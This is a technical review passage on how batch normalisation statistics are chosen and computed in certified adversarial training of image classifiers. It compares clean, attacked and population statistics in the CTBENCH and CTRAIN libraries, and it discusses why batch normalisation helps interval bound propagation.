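The description of SHIELD's interval layer defines the batch statistics but gives no separate rule for testing. If the stored statistics came from clean data, every channel would grow by a factor of √(1 + r²/Var(c)) when the network switched from training to testing, again assuming that the centres match the clean values. The factor is 1.12 for the batch of four, 1.41 when the radius equals the standard deviation of the centres, and 2.24 when it is twice as large.

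With β = 0, this growth scales the centre and the radius by the same factor, and the ReLU preserves that scaling. The growth still changes the network, because the channels with the widest intervals grow most. Training has given those channels a small scale, and switching to test mode increases their influence on the next layer.

With a nonzero β, the choice of statistics can also change whether a neuron is active, inactive or unstable. For γ = 1 and β = 1.4, the first interval in the batch of four is [0.06, 0.95] with joined statistics, so the neuron is active throughout the box. With clean statistics the interval is [−0.1, 0.9], so the neuron is unstable. At β = 0.47, the neuron is instead unstable with joined statistics and inactive with clean ones.

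Storing the joined statistics would avoid this jump, but ordinary images would then go through a σ that includes the width of the training boxes. The size of both effects depends on ε. In the main experiments on Split CIFAR-100, Krukowski and colleagues trained with ε = 0.005, which is less than 2/255, so the two rules should give similar values in the early layers but may differ in deeper layers, where intervals are wider.

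### Separate statistics in adversarial training

The idea that clean and attacked images need different statistics comes from work on adversarial training without certificates. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a 152-layer residual network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with perturbations of up to 16/255. A network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images kept 20.9% accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack, while one trained only on attacked images kept 39.2%.

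Their explanation was that clean and attacked images come from different distributions, and that BN estimates poor statistics for the mixture. They tested this by giving the network two sets of BN layers, one for each kind of image, while sharing the convolutional filters. With the layers for attacked images, the network kept 38.3% accuracy under attack. With the layers for clean images, it reached 79.3% accuracy on clean images, slightly above the 78.9% of a network trained on clean images only. In 20 randomly chosen channels, attacked images gave larger running means and variances than clean ones.

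The result has exceptions that cover much of certified training. Xie and Yuille found no such harm from the mixture at a maximum perturbation of 8/255, and they cite earlier work that found none on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Those are the usual data sets for certified training, and the usual radii on the colour images are no larger than 8/255. So it is less worrying that De Palma, Bunel and colleagues evaluate with statistics from clean and attacked images together, the kind of mixture that failed on ImageNet.

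With two sets of BN layers, someone also has to choose which to use at test time, when nobody knows whether an image has been attacked. Xie and Yuille measured each set separately. *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020) argues that choosing the set by hand requires this knowledge in advance, and keeps separate statistics for several types of input. The problem is worse for a certificate, because the box around an image contains the clean image and every attacked version, so the verifier has to bound one function over all of them. If the network used a gate to choose between sets of statistics, the gate would be part of that function and would need bounds too.

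Later work also showed that statistics have a large effect but don't make a network robust by themselves. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) found that the population statistics of a network trained on clean images did not match the batch statistics of attacked images. On MNIST, using the test batch's statistics instead raised accuracy under an iterative attack from 7% to 69%. However, predictions then depend on the other images in the batch, which rules out an ordinary certificate.

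*On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (2022) took the opposite approach, passing attacked images through a network to update only μ and σ, but this did not produce useful robustness. Training only γ and β on attacked images lowered the error under attack only from 99.8% to 85.3%. The paper concludes that neither step is enough alone, and that robustness comes from combining updated statistics with parameters learned from attacked images. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille kept filters learned from clean images and fine-tuned the BN layers on attacked images, but accuracy under attack stayed at 0%.

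### The replies on each side

The need for a consistent ordering of the losses is the best argument for attacked statistics, but clean statistics meet it just as well if both passes use the same constants. In the example above, the attacked value 1.5 becomes −0.5 under the clean constants, which is the upper end of its interval. Mao and colleagues use clean statistics for both the attack and the bounds.

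Defenders of clean statistics can also answer the finding that attacked images have different statistics. At test time μ and σ are frozen, so an attacker can change the activations but not the constants that normalise them. IBP training bounds the output for every perturbed activation under fixed constants. If attacked activations fit the clean constants badly, the worst-case loss includes any resulting errors, and training reduces that loss. Ordinary adversarial training in training mode lacks this protection because it normalises attacked images with their own statistics.

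Normalisation statistics computed from attacked images depend on the attack, but this is a weaker objection when nearly all the loss depends on it too. With 99.6% of the loss weight on attacked images, the choice of attack already affects almost every part of the gradient. Still, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues use an eight-step attack for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and a one-step attack on their other benchmarks, so the statistics behind their IBP bounds are not quite comparable across benchmarks.

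Experimenters can choose the test statistics separately, which also answers the claim that clean statistics match test conditions. Xie and Yuille trained a network only on attacked images, then fine-tuned its BN layers on clean ones, and its clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. Filters learned from attacked images can therefore work well with clean statistics, but the fine-tuned network's robustness needs to be measured again.

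If the statistics change after training, the bounds at test time also differ from the ones that training tightened. In the batch of four, the attacked statistics gave the first value the interval [−1.51, −0.30]. Statistics from an equal mix of the clean and attacked values would give [−1.48, −0.40], and clean statistics would give [−1.5, −0.5]. Larger batches would not remove these differences, because the differences come from the kind of input and not from sampling. Using clean statistics in both training and testing avoids them, and so does using attacked statistics in both, as De Palma, Durand and colleagues do. The second option normalises clean images with constants estimated from attacked ones, which is hard to justify when most of a classifier's inputs are clean.

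## One set of statistics per training step

Even after choosing clean or attacked images as the source of μ and σ, the code may use different values in different parts of a training step, which can include a loss on clean images, a PGD attack, an IBP pass and several partial gradient computations. Mao and colleagues argue that a program should set the statistics once per batch, as standard training does. They found two places where earlier certified-training code broke this rule. They add that papers had ignored both problems, so researchers could discover them only by reading the implementations closely.

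### Batches processed in pieces

A batch may not fit in a GPU's memory, especially in certified training, where the backward pass also needs the stored activations of the interval pass. Gradient accumulation avoids this problem by splitting the batch into pieces, running a forward and a backward pass on each, adding up the gradients and updating the weights once at the end. In a network without BN, this gives the same update as processing the whole batch at once, because the loss is a sum over images. BN in training mode changes the update, because it computes μ and σ separately for each piece.

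Splitting the batch 1, 1, 3, 3 into (1, 1) and (3, 3) gives the first piece μ = 1 and the second μ = 3. Every value then equals the mean of its piece, so BN outputs 0 for all four. Normalising the whole batch would have given −1, −1, 1 and 1. Normalising the pieces separately erases the only difference between the images in this channel, and no later layer can recover it from the channel's output.

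The effect on the intervals is even worse. Both pieces have σ = 0, so the denominator contains only its small constant, and with PyTorch's default a radius of 0.5 becomes 0.5/√0.00001, or about 158. In the two-class example, where the logit of class A minus the logit of class B is 2a − 1, the worst-case loss of a class B image rises from 0.31 with whole-batch statistics to about 315.

This split is extreme because each piece contains only one class. The other two ways to pair up the four images put a 1 and a 3 in each piece, which gives the right statistics. With random pieces, the main problem is noise in the statistics. In a fully connected layer, the mean of 16 images is typically off by σ/√16, or 25% of a standard deviation, compared with 9% for 128 images. Accumulating eight pieces of 16 therefore averages the gradient over 128 images but still normalises with statistics from only 16.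 Mao and colleagues conclude that accumulation becomes ineffective because the quality of the statistics depends heavily on batch size.

Ordinary training has the same problem. GradientAccumulator's *Batch Normalization*, a documentation page for an add-on to the Keras library, warns that Keras's own BN layer is not directly compatible with gradient accumulation and offers a replacement.

Pooling the statistics of the pieces afterwards is too late. The pieces above have means 1 and 3 and variances 0, so the pooled variance is the average variance plus the variance of the means, 0 + 1 = 1, which is correct for this layer. But the layer has already passed on zeros, so the next BN layer computes its statistics from the wrong activations.

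Mao and colleagues therefore first run the whole clean batch through the network, record μ and σ at every BN layer, and use these values for every piece. A forward pass doesn't need to store activations if no backward pass follows, so a batch that is too large to train on at once may still fit in memory. They describe the extra computation as small, because a forward pass usually takes much less computation than a full update in certified training.

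However, using the full-batch values of μ and σ isn't enough to reproduce the full-batch gradient. If the piece (3, 3) treats μ = 2 and σ = 1 as constants, scaling up the weights before BN raises its outputs, so the gradient may favour larger weights. In a full-batch step, μ and σ would grow with the weights and cancel the effect. Including this dependence exactly requires derivatives with respect to the activations of all the pieces, and accumulation is meant to avoid storing those activations.

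How much this matters depends on why someone accumulates gradients. Kaulen and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that larger batches hurt certified training, although they used 512 images per batch to make full use of their GPUs. Related work usually uses 128 on the colour images. Accumulation is then mainly useful for fitting a batch of 128 on a small GPU, which is also the case where the statistics of each piece would be noisiest.

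### Two networks in one step

The other problem affects methods that run an attack. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier code typically used the running statistics for both the PGD attack and the robust loss, but the batch statistics for the natural loss. Since μ and σ are part of the network, each step trained two different networks with shared weights.

This makes it hard to combine the losses. CTBENCH minimises

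L = (1 − w) · (natural loss) + w · (robust loss) + regularisation

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the robust loss depends on the training method. At w = 1 the natural loss drops out, so the mismatch between the two losses does no harm. For any w strictly between 0 and 1, the sum mixes the losses of two networks, and only one network will be deployed.

The mixture can even make the robust loss lower than the natural loss. Suppose the running mean is 1.7 when the batch 1, 1, 3, 3 arrives, σ is 1 for both sets of statistics, and each value can move by 0.1. A class A image has the value 3. With the batch mean of 2, a is 1 and the natural loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31. The worst case in the box is 2.9, which the running mean normalises to a = 1.2, giving a robust loss of 0.22. The box contains the clean image, so the true worst-case loss can't be lower than the clean one. With the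 batch statistics, a is 0.9 and the robust loss is 0.37, which is higher than the natural loss.

The gradients of the two losses also differ. The robust loss uses running statistics, which are stored constants, so scaling up the weights before BN can lower it, at least until the running statistics adjust. The same scaling doesn't change the natural loss, which uses batch statistics.

Xie and Yuille showed that training two networks with shared filters and separate sets of BN layers can work. But they kept both sets, while certified training produces a single network that has to be accurate on clean images and robust around them.

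Plain IBP training runs no attack, so its two losses can easily share statistics. The fix matters most to methods such as MTL-IBP and SABR. Mao and colleagues tried w = 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 for six certified-training methods on five benchmarks. The best setting was below 1 in seven of the thirty cases, and all seven involved methods that use attacks at the smaller radii (0.1 on MNIST, 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet). For plain IBP they chose w = 1 everywhere, but Kaulen and colleagues, who let the weight change during training and searched a wider range, found that more weight on the clean loss gave plain IBP better trade-offs.

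### The repaired step

CTBENCH sets μ and σ in the clean pass and holds them fixed for the PGD attack and the IBP pass. All the losses, and any weighted sum of them, are therefore computed on the same network. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best setting weighted the natural loss by 0.1, the adversarial loss by 0.891 and the IBP loss by 0.009.

According to the README from Mao and colleagues' project, one function computes the natural loss and sets the BN statistics, which then stay the same until the next call. This makes it hard to mix statistics within a step by accident. A user who prefers attacked statistics can call the function on attacked images instead, so setting the statistics once per step is compatible with either side of the dispute over clean and attacked images.

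Mao and colleagues measure training time per batch in units of T, the time for a standard forward and backward pass. Plain IBP takes 2T, while SABR and MTL-IBP take (M + 2)T, where M is the number of attack steps including restarts. An extra clean forward pass takes less than T. The documentation page *mtl ibp* for CTRAIN, another training library, gives defaults of one attack step and one start, so training takes 3T and the clean pass would add less than a third. With eight steps and three restarts, training takes 26T and the pass adds less than 4%.

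### The case for running statistics in the attack

Using running statistics in the attack makes the attacked network closer to the deployed one, which also uses stored constants. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues run the attack in evaluation mode but compute both losses with the statistics of the attacked batch, so only the attack uses a different network.

This inconsistency is much milder, because any point the attack proposes in the box gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case loss, whichever network the attack used to find it. The point may be a poor one, though. Suppose β = 0.6, σ = 1 and an image has a in [0.5, 1.5]. The image belongs to class B, so a higher a is harmful. With the batch mean of 2, the BN output at a = 1.5 is 0.1, and a search that starts close to that end finds a useful gradient. With a running mean of 2.2, the output there is −0.1. The neuron is then inactive and its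 gradient is zero throughout the box, so the attack can't discover that raising a is harmful.

The running statistics are closer than the batch statistics to those of the deployed network if the weights are changing slowly enough. PyTorch's running mean gives a weight of 0.1 to the current batch, 0.09 to the one before, and so on. For independent batches, this is as noisy as an average of 19 batches. With 128 images per batch in a fully connected layer, the noise is about 2% of σ, compared with 9% for a single batch. But if the true mean drifts steadily, the running mean lags behind it by nine steps of drift. In this example, the running mean is more accurate than the batch mean only when the true mean drifts by less than about 1% of σ per step.

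Running statistics may better represent the deployed network late in training, when the weights change slowly. Even then, attacking the network whose loss is being minimised finds its worst case more directly. In CTBENCH, using batch statistics also doesn't make the attack on one image depend on the attacks on the others, because the statistics from the clean images stay fixed while the attack runs.

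### Statistics at test time

The same lag affects the final network if it keeps its running statistics. With a momentum of 0.1, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the old value remains after ten steps, and less than 1% after 44. An epoch of CIFAR-10 has about 390 steps at a batch size of 128, so the running statistics reflect only about the last tenth of an epoch, during which the weights were still changing.

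A small lag can matter to a verifier. Suppose a channel's mean jumps from 1.4 to 1.6 and stays there. Five steps later the running mean is about 1.48. If β = 0, a neuron with the interval [0.5, 1.5] is inactive under the true mean of 1.6 but unstable under the running mean, which lies inside the interval. The verifier may then have to split on this neuron, which would be unnecessary with the true mean.

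Mao and colleagues avoid the lag by testing with population statistics, following Wu and Johnson's 2021 review *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*. A program can compute these statistics by pooling the batch statistics at each layer, using the rule given above for the pieces of a batch. The sample can be the whole training set.

Gathering population statistics adds little computation to certified training, although the extra work is the usual objection to it. *Exponential Moving Average Normalization for Self-supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) describes running statistics as the practical and efficient substitute, because gathering population statistics takes an additional stage that may be undesirable. In certified training, that stage needs only clean forward passes, which Mao and colleagues note take much less computation than the robust loss. One pass over the training set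 at the end takes less computation than one epoch of standard training, while 160 epochs of plain IBP take about as much as 320 epochs of standard training. The README also describes an option that resets the statistics from the full training set after every epoch, and recommends making it the default. This takes more computation, but it lets the user compare networks from different epochs without the lag of running statistics.

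The benefit for the final network is probably modest. CTBENCH divides the learning rate by 5 twice, so on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the last 20 of 160 epochs run at 1/25 of the initial rate. The weights then change much less per step, so the running statistics lag less. The lag should be worse earlier, while the learning rate is high and ε is still rising.

### Statistics after weight averaging

Population statistics are needed when the final weights are an average. Stochastic weight averaging takes the mean of the weights from several points late in training, in the hope that the result generalises better. Mao and colleagues use it for methods such as MTL-IBP, whose training has no metric for choosing the best epoch. The averaged network never processed a training batch, so it has no running statistics of its own.

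Copying the last network's statistics is wrong because they describe different weights. Averaging the stored statistics doesn't work either, even at the first BN layer. The convolution before it is linear, so the averaged filter's mean response is the average of the saved filters' means, but its variance is generally not the average of their variances. If two saved filters' responses each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is c, the averaged filter's response has a variance of (1 + c)/2. For c = 0.5 its standard deviation is 0.87, so dividing by the stored value of 1 makes the channel's outputs 13% too small. For c = 0.9 the error is under 3%. Filters saved close together late in training should have highly correlated responses, which keeps the error small at this layer, but later layers receive the distorted activations and have mismatched statistics too. After the first ReLU, the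 means don't average correctly either.

A new pass over the training images with the averaged weights avoids all of this. According to the CTBENCH README, weight averaging does no harm but usually doesn't improve test accuracy.

### What CTBENCH and CTRAIN do

Kaulen and colleagues used *CTRAIN*, a library from RWTH Aachen University that builds on auto_LiRPA and implements most of the same methods. They chose its standard settings because they considered it unclear whether the choice of statistics makes a decisive difference. Those settings follow Shi and colleagues for IBP and CROWN-IBP, and De Palma, Bunel and colleagues for SABR and MTL-IBP. CROWN-IBP tightens IBP's output bounds with linear bounds. The table compares the rules, assuming that CTRAIN also copies the evaluation-mode attack.

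| Library and method | PGD attack | IBP bounds | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTBENCH, all certified methods | Clean batch | Clean batch | Population statistics |
| CTRAIN, IBP and CROWN-IBP | No attack | Clean batch | Statistics from clean images |
| CTRAIN, SABR and MTL-IBP | Running statistics | Attacked batch | Statistics from clean and attacked images |

Comparing IBP with MTL-IBP inside CTRAIN therefore also compares two normalisation rules. CTBENCH applies one rule to every method, but the repairs also made it possible to tune w over new values, so its accuracy gains can't be attributed to the statistics alone.

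## Why batch normalisation helps certified training

The benchmark studies by Mao and colleagues and by Kaulen and colleagues treat BN statistics differently, but both use BN before every ReLU in all their networks and cite Shi and colleagues for its benefit. Shi and colleagues' 2021 experiments are still the main direct evidence, because later papers have generally adopted BN and not compared it with the same network trained without it.

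Batch normalisation (BN) can only help certified training by leading it to better weights. In test mode, each BN layer can be merged into a neighbouring affine layer without changing the outputs or the IBP box, so for every certified network with BN there is an equally certifiable network without it.

### Why IBP training switches neurons off

An inactive ReLU passes no width to the next layer, while an active one passes on its whole interval. Shi and colleagues argue that training on IBP bounds therefore pushes neurons to become inactive, and that the classifier performs worse when too many do.

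The two-class example, where the logit of class A minus the logit of class B is 2a − 1, can illustrate the pressure to switch the neuron off. Suppose the radius after BN is 1.5 instead of 0.5. Then a lies in [0, 2.5] for a class A image and in [0, 0.5] for a class B image. The worst-case losses are 1.31 and 0.69, which average 1.00. If training switches the neuron off, a is 0 for every image and the average drops to 0.81, even though the network now misclassifies every class A image. The average loss is the same with the neuron on or off at a radius of 1, and below that it is lower with the neuron on.

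The clean loss works against this. With equal weights on the clean and worst-case losses, the total at a radius of 1.5 is 0.66 with the neuron on and 0.81 with it off. Shi and colleagues train on the worst-case loss without a clean term, so their networks don't have this protection.

Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) independently observed the same tendency in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Most neurons in their IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network were inactive throughout the box, whereas more than 95% were unstable in a normally trained network. They argue that an inactive neuron may stop learning, because neither the clean loss nor the IBP loss can send a gradient through it, and that a network whose activations are mostly zero can represent less. Shi and colleagues add that the imbalance gets worse when ε rises to its target over fewer epochs.

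BN can prevent some of these losses. Suppose a neuron has the values 1, 1, 3 and 3 over a batch, and an update to the earlier layers lowers them all by 4. Without BN, the ReLU receives −3, −3, −1 and −1, so at a radius of 0.5 the neuron is inactive for the whole batch and gets no gradient. With BN, the ReLU still receives −1, −1, 1 and 1. However, BN doesn't remove the incentive to switch the neuron off, and training can still do so by lowering β to −1.5.

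### Where the BN layers go

Shi and colleagues tested batch normalisation on CNN7 with CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They trained five networks per setting and measured verified error with IBP alone. The table gives means and standard deviations for plain IBP training, without the special initialisation and extra loss terms they also propose.

| BN layers | Verified error, 70 epochs | Verified error, 160 epochs | Standard error, 70 epochs | Standard error, 160 epochs |
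|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.18 ± 0.18% | 69.43 ± 0.28% | 59.33 ± 0.70% | 57.08 ± 0.29% |
| After convolutions only | 71.12 ± 0.42% | 69.21 ± 0.30% | 61.95 ± 0.80% | 57.21 ± 0.65% |
| After convolutions and the hidden linear layer | 69.88 ± 0.10% | 67.01 ± 0.29% | 58.72 ± 0.27% | 53.80 ± 0.71% |

With 160 epochs of training, adding BN after the convolutions made no clear difference. Adding it after the hidden linear layer lowered verified error by another 2.20 points and standard error by 3.41. Earlier versions of CNN7 did not use BN there.

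Shi and colleagues don't explain why this layer matters so much. Its size may be part of the reason, since its 32,768 inputs and 512 units give it about 16.8 million weights, nearly all of the network's parameters. A convolutional filter that is inactive at one position may also be active at another, while a unit in the linear layer has only one activation per image.

The balance explanation fits the 70-epoch results less well. Verified error was 0.94 points higher with partial BN than with none, and only 0.30 points lower with full BN, compared with 2.42 points lower on the longer schedule. In the 70-epoch runs, ε reached its target in 20 epochs instead of 80, which should have left more inactive neurons for BN to reactivate. Either BN needs longer training to help much, or something else limits the short runs.

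### Centring and scaling separately

Shi and colleagues also tried subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and dividing without subtracting, again with 160 epochs. The active and inactive columns show the number of neurons that stay active or inactive throughout the box.

| Operation | Active | Inactive | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.37% | 90.57% | 57.36% | 69.91% |
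| Centring only | 13.48% | 84.73% | 55.36% | 68.07% |
| Scaling only | 16.94% | 80.40% | 54.41% | 67.78% |
| Both | 21.30% | 75.90% | 51.72% | 65.58% |

The errors with both operations match those of Shi and colleagues' complete method, so these runs evidently used the special initialisation and the extra loss terms. BN lowers verified error by 4.33 points in this table, but by 2.42 in the plain runs, which lack these additions. Without BN, the additions do not seem to help, since verified error is 69.91% with them and 69.43% without.

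Centring alone gains 1.84 points and scaling alone gains 2.13, which nearly add up to the gain from using both. Centring kept more neurons active, as expected, but scaling raised the active share even more. This is surprising because dividing an interval by a positive number can't move either end across zero, so with β = 0 and the weights fixed, scaling changes no neuron's state. The extra active neurons must have come from scaling's effect on how the weights changed during training.

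Shi and colleagues describe BN as shifting the centre of the bounds to zero, before BN applies γ and β. With clean statistics this is only approximately true, because the clean activations are no longer the centres of the intervals after the first ReLU. If a neuron's interval has radius r and is centred on its clean value c, the centre of the ReLU's output interval is (r − |c|)/2 above the clean output when the neuron is unstable, and equal to the clean output otherwise.

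How much this matters depends on the number of unstable neurons. Müller and colleagues found only 1.18% of neurons unstable in an IBP-trained network at 2/255, and the shares in the table above imply 1.8% to 2.8% at 8/255, so the approximation should be good by the end of training. It is poorer at the start, when Shi and colleagues found nearly all neurons unstable. Other rules centre different quantities. The joined bounds of Krukowski and colleagues centre the boxes themselves, while De Palma, Bunel and colleagues centre the attacked activations.

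Even exact centring need not make half the neurons active. The values 1, 1, 1 and 5 have mean 2 and normalise to about −0.58 three times and 1.73 once, so with β = 0 only one in four is active. Müller and colleagues observed that the inputs to ReLUs in trained networks tend towards negative values. Shi and colleagues still found three in four neurons inactive when they used both halves of BN.

### Easier optimisation

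BN also speeds up ordinary training, without interval bounds, and Shi and colleagues cite work that attributes this to a smoother loss surface. They conjecture that scaling helps certified training for the same reason. If a network is easier to optimise, training may be less likely to lower the loss trivially by switching neurons off. If so, a larger share of active neurons would be partly a by-product of better training, and some of the gain in accuracy would have occurred without it.

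Results for CROWN-IBP support a general benefit. The linear bounds it uses during the warm-up are tight for both active and inactive neurons, so training favours inactive neurons less, and Shi and colleagues counted about 19% active neurons without any extra loss terms. BN still lowered its verified error from 68.02% to 66.93%. With loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly instead of every logit difference, verified error fell from 76.11% to 68.8%. This gain of more than seven points is hard to attribute to a better balance between active and inactive neurons, because CROWN-IBP suffers less from imbalance.

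There is also good evidence that inactive neurons do harm by themselves. Lyu and colleagues trained the large network from the original IBP experiments without BN. With ordinary ReLUs, its verified error at 8/255 was 70.81%. They then gave the ReLU a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, so that inactive neurons received a small gradient, and reduced the slope to zero during training. Verified error fell to 68.32%, even though the finished network again used ordinary ReLUs.

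Lyu and colleagues' own activation function also has a flat stretch on the right, at a learned height, so perturbations can leave a neuron's output unchanged even when that output is well above zero. This reduced verified error to 67.26%, close to the 67.01% that Shi and colleagues reached with full BN in the plain runs. The first of these changes accounts for about 70% of the gain, which suggests that the blocked gradients did more harm than the lost capacity. The comparison is limited, though, because Lyu and colleagues took the ReLU result from earlier papers rather than retraining the network, and their schedule had 3,200 epochs against 160.

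Shi and colleagues also use a loss term that directly encourages balance. Adding it to a network that already had full BN and their initialisation reduced verified error from 67.63% to 66.46%. So balance seems to matter, and BN does not fully correct the imbalance.

### A fixed scale

BN also fixes the scale of each layer. Another of Shi and colleagues' extra loss terms penalises wide hidden intervals during the warm-up, and they point out that a network without BN can reduce this penalty by making its layer outputs small. Suppose training halves the weights and biases of the first layer and doubles the weights of the second. Since a ReLU preserves positive scaling, the network computes the same function and is no more robust, but the penalty falls because the first layer's intervals are half as wide. With BN after the first layer, this rescaling doesn't help, because the interval radius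 r and the standard deviation σ both halve and r/σ stays the same.

This is a convincing reason why the extra terms need BN, and it fits the finding that they did not help without it. But it can't explain the 2.42 points that BN gained in the plain runs, because the plain IBP loss depends only on the output bounds, and moving scale from one hidden layer to another doesn't change them.

Batch normalisation (BN) does not stop the network from shrinking its final outputs, because no BN layer follows the last linear layer. With or without BN, a ten-class network can reduce an image's worst-case loss from any value above ln 10 (about 2.30) to ln 10 by shrinking all its logits to zero.

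### Better networks with fewer active neurons

If inactive neurons are harmful, better training methods should leave fewer of them. Mao and colleagues checked this by measuring the share of neurons that are active on the clean image. With ordinary training, 43.0% were active on MNIST and 35.8% on CIFAR-10, so most neurons were inactive even without interval bounds in training. Shi and colleagues counted only neurons that stay active throughout the box, but the two measures nearly agree for IBP-trained networks. In Müller and colleagues' IBP network, 26.2% of neurons were active on the clean image and 25.6% were active throughout the box.

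TAPS applies IBP to the first part of a network and a PGD search to the rest. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP both switched off more neurons than plain IBP, but at ε = 0.3 both kept more neurons active. The accuracies below are averages over three seeds.

| Method | Natural, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.1 | Natural, ε = 0.3 | Certified, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.86 ± 0.06% | 98.25 ± 0.03% | 98.55 ± 0.02% | 93.82 ± 0.10% |
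| TAPS | 99.20 ± 0.05% | 98.50 ± 0.04% | 98.58 ± 0.03% | 93.90 ± 0.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 99.16 ± 0.03% | 98.31 ± 0.06% | 98.75 ± 0.02% | 93.82 ± 0.21% |

At the smaller radius, TAPS clearly beat IBP on both measures with fewer active neurons. MTL-IBP was clearly ahead in natural accuracy, but its lead in certified accuracy was only about one standard deviation. At the larger radius, the additional active neurons came with higher natural accuracy for MTL-IBP but no detectable gain in certified accuracy for either method. Mao and colleagues suggest that what matters is the ability to keep as many neurons active as the task needs.

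The methods' settings also differed. At ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP used an L1 penalty on the weights five times as strong as IBP's, which may have switched off some neurons by itself. That can't explain the switched-off neurons in TAPS, whose penalty was half as strong as IBP's. MTL-IBP and TAPS also put 30% of the loss weight on clean images, where IBP put none, and this could have raised accuracy regardless of any change in neuron activity.

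The finding counts against using the number of active neurons as a measure of quality, but it comes from the benchmark where spare neurons matter least. Mao and colleagues give MNIST at ε = 0.1 as a case where the network has sufficient capacity. Capacity appears scarcer on CIFAR-10. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) compares IBP-trained versions of CNN7 at 0.5 to 16 times the usual width and reports that more width improved certified accuracy in every setting.

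The pattern on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 also fits the balance explanation better. With SABR, which applies IBP to a smaller box, 35.9% of neurons were active on clean images, against 26.2% with IBP. Müller and colleagues report certified accuracies of 62.84% for SABR and 52.85% for IBP. But SABR's smaller boxes also constrain the weights less, which could explain both the additional active neurons and the higher accuracy. At 8/255, Mao and colleagues found that none of the certified methods kept more neurons active.

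### What the ablations cannot separate

The share of active neurons is an outcome of training, and Shi and colleagues never varied it while holding everything else about BN fixed. Across their four combinations of centring and scaling, verified error falls whenever the active share rises. Better balance between active and inactive neurons could cause the lower error, or easier optimisation could cause both. The extra loss terms complicate the comparison further, since one rewards balance and the other works properly only with BN.

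BN also changes how training responds to the learning rate, because it cancels the scale of the weights and so changes the effect of an update of a given size. Shi and colleagues list one initial learning rate, 0.0005, for all their models. A network without BN might do better with another value, which would shrink BN's advantage. This is a serious possibility because Kaulen and colleagues found much undertuning in published results for certified training.

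Both BN ablations use one architecture, one data set and one radius. Shi and colleagues also report results at 2/255, but only for networks with full BN. If the balance explanation is right, BN should help MTL-IBP less at that radius, because MTL-IBP gives the IBP loss less than 1% of the weight there and so puts much less pressure on neurons to switch off. If BN helps by making optimisation easier, the benefit need not shrink in the same way.

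## Keeping bounds tight from layer to layer

BN rescales each layer's activations, but IBP intervals still widen as they pass through the network. There are two main ways to deal with this. One is to train on the whole box and keep the intervals narrow, so that IBP alone can certify the trained network. The other is to accept loose IBP bounds, give them a limited role in the training loss, and use complete verification to certify the network. The second approach certifies many more images at small perturbation radii, but almost the same number at larger radii.

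### How fast intervals grow at initialisation

Shi and colleagues calculate how much the average interval widens in one layer of an untrained network without BN. Suppose a neuron has n inputs and independent random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative. The width of its interval is the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. On average, the affine layer therefore multiplies the width by n · E|W|, where E|W| is the mean absolute weight.

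The ReLU then halves the average width. For any interval [l, u], the output width for [l, u] and the output width for its mirror image [−u, −l] add up to u − l. For example, [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3] and [−3, 1] becomes [0, 1], and the two widths add up to 4. With symmetric weights, an interval and its mirror image are equally likely, so half the width survives on average. From one affine layer to the next, the average width changes by the growth factor

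(n/2) · E|W|

Common initialisation schemes scale weights in proportion to 1/√n. This keeps clean activations at a stable size because positive and negative terms partly cancel. The terms in an interval's width are all positive, so they don't cancel, and the width grows by a factor proportional to √n at each layer. For PyTorch's default, a form of Xavier initialisation, E|W| is 1/(2√n) and the growth factor is √n/4.

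In CNN7, n is 27 for the first convolution, 576 for the next two, 1,152 for the last two and 32,768 for the hidden linear layer. No ReLU comes before the first convolution, so its growth factor is n · E|W|, or 2.6. The factor is about 6 for each of the next two convolutions, 8.5 for each of the last two and 45 for the hidden linear layer. The product of all six is about 300,000, so at ε = 8/255, an input box 0.063 wide would produce intervals about 19,000 wide at the hidden linear layer.

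### IBP initialisation

Shi and colleagues make the growth factor 1 by drawing each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2π)/n. For a normal distribution with mean 0, E|W| is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, which here is 2/n, so the growth factor is (n/2) · (2/n) = 1. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, doubles the width, so they halve the weights that follow it.

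This initialisation makes the clean signal very weak. In the hidden linear layer of CNN7, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.000077, about 42 times smaller than with Xavier initialisation. If the layer's inputs vary independently across images with a standard deviation of 1, its outputs have a standard deviation of only √(2π/n), or 0.014. The intervals therefore keep their width, but the outputs barely differ between images. Shi and colleagues note that the lower variance may harm early training, when ε is small and the task is close to ordinary classification.

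### What batch normalisation does to the growth factor

The derivation leaves out BN, which divides by the standard deviation σ. When σ is 0.014, this multiplies every width by about 72. With Xavier initialisation, the affine layer multiplies the widths by 45 and σ is 0.58, so the combined factor is 78. The two schemes give nearly the same widths after BN because the scale of the weights cancels.

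Shi and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and measured the growth. They trained CNN7 with BN in every layer on CIFAR-10 and took the logarithm of the ratio of the mean width at the last layer to the mean width at the input. In the first epoch it was 16.29 without IBP initialisation and 11.56 with it. If the logarithms are natural, IBP initialisation made the growth about 113 times smaller, but the mean width still grew by a factor of about 100,000.

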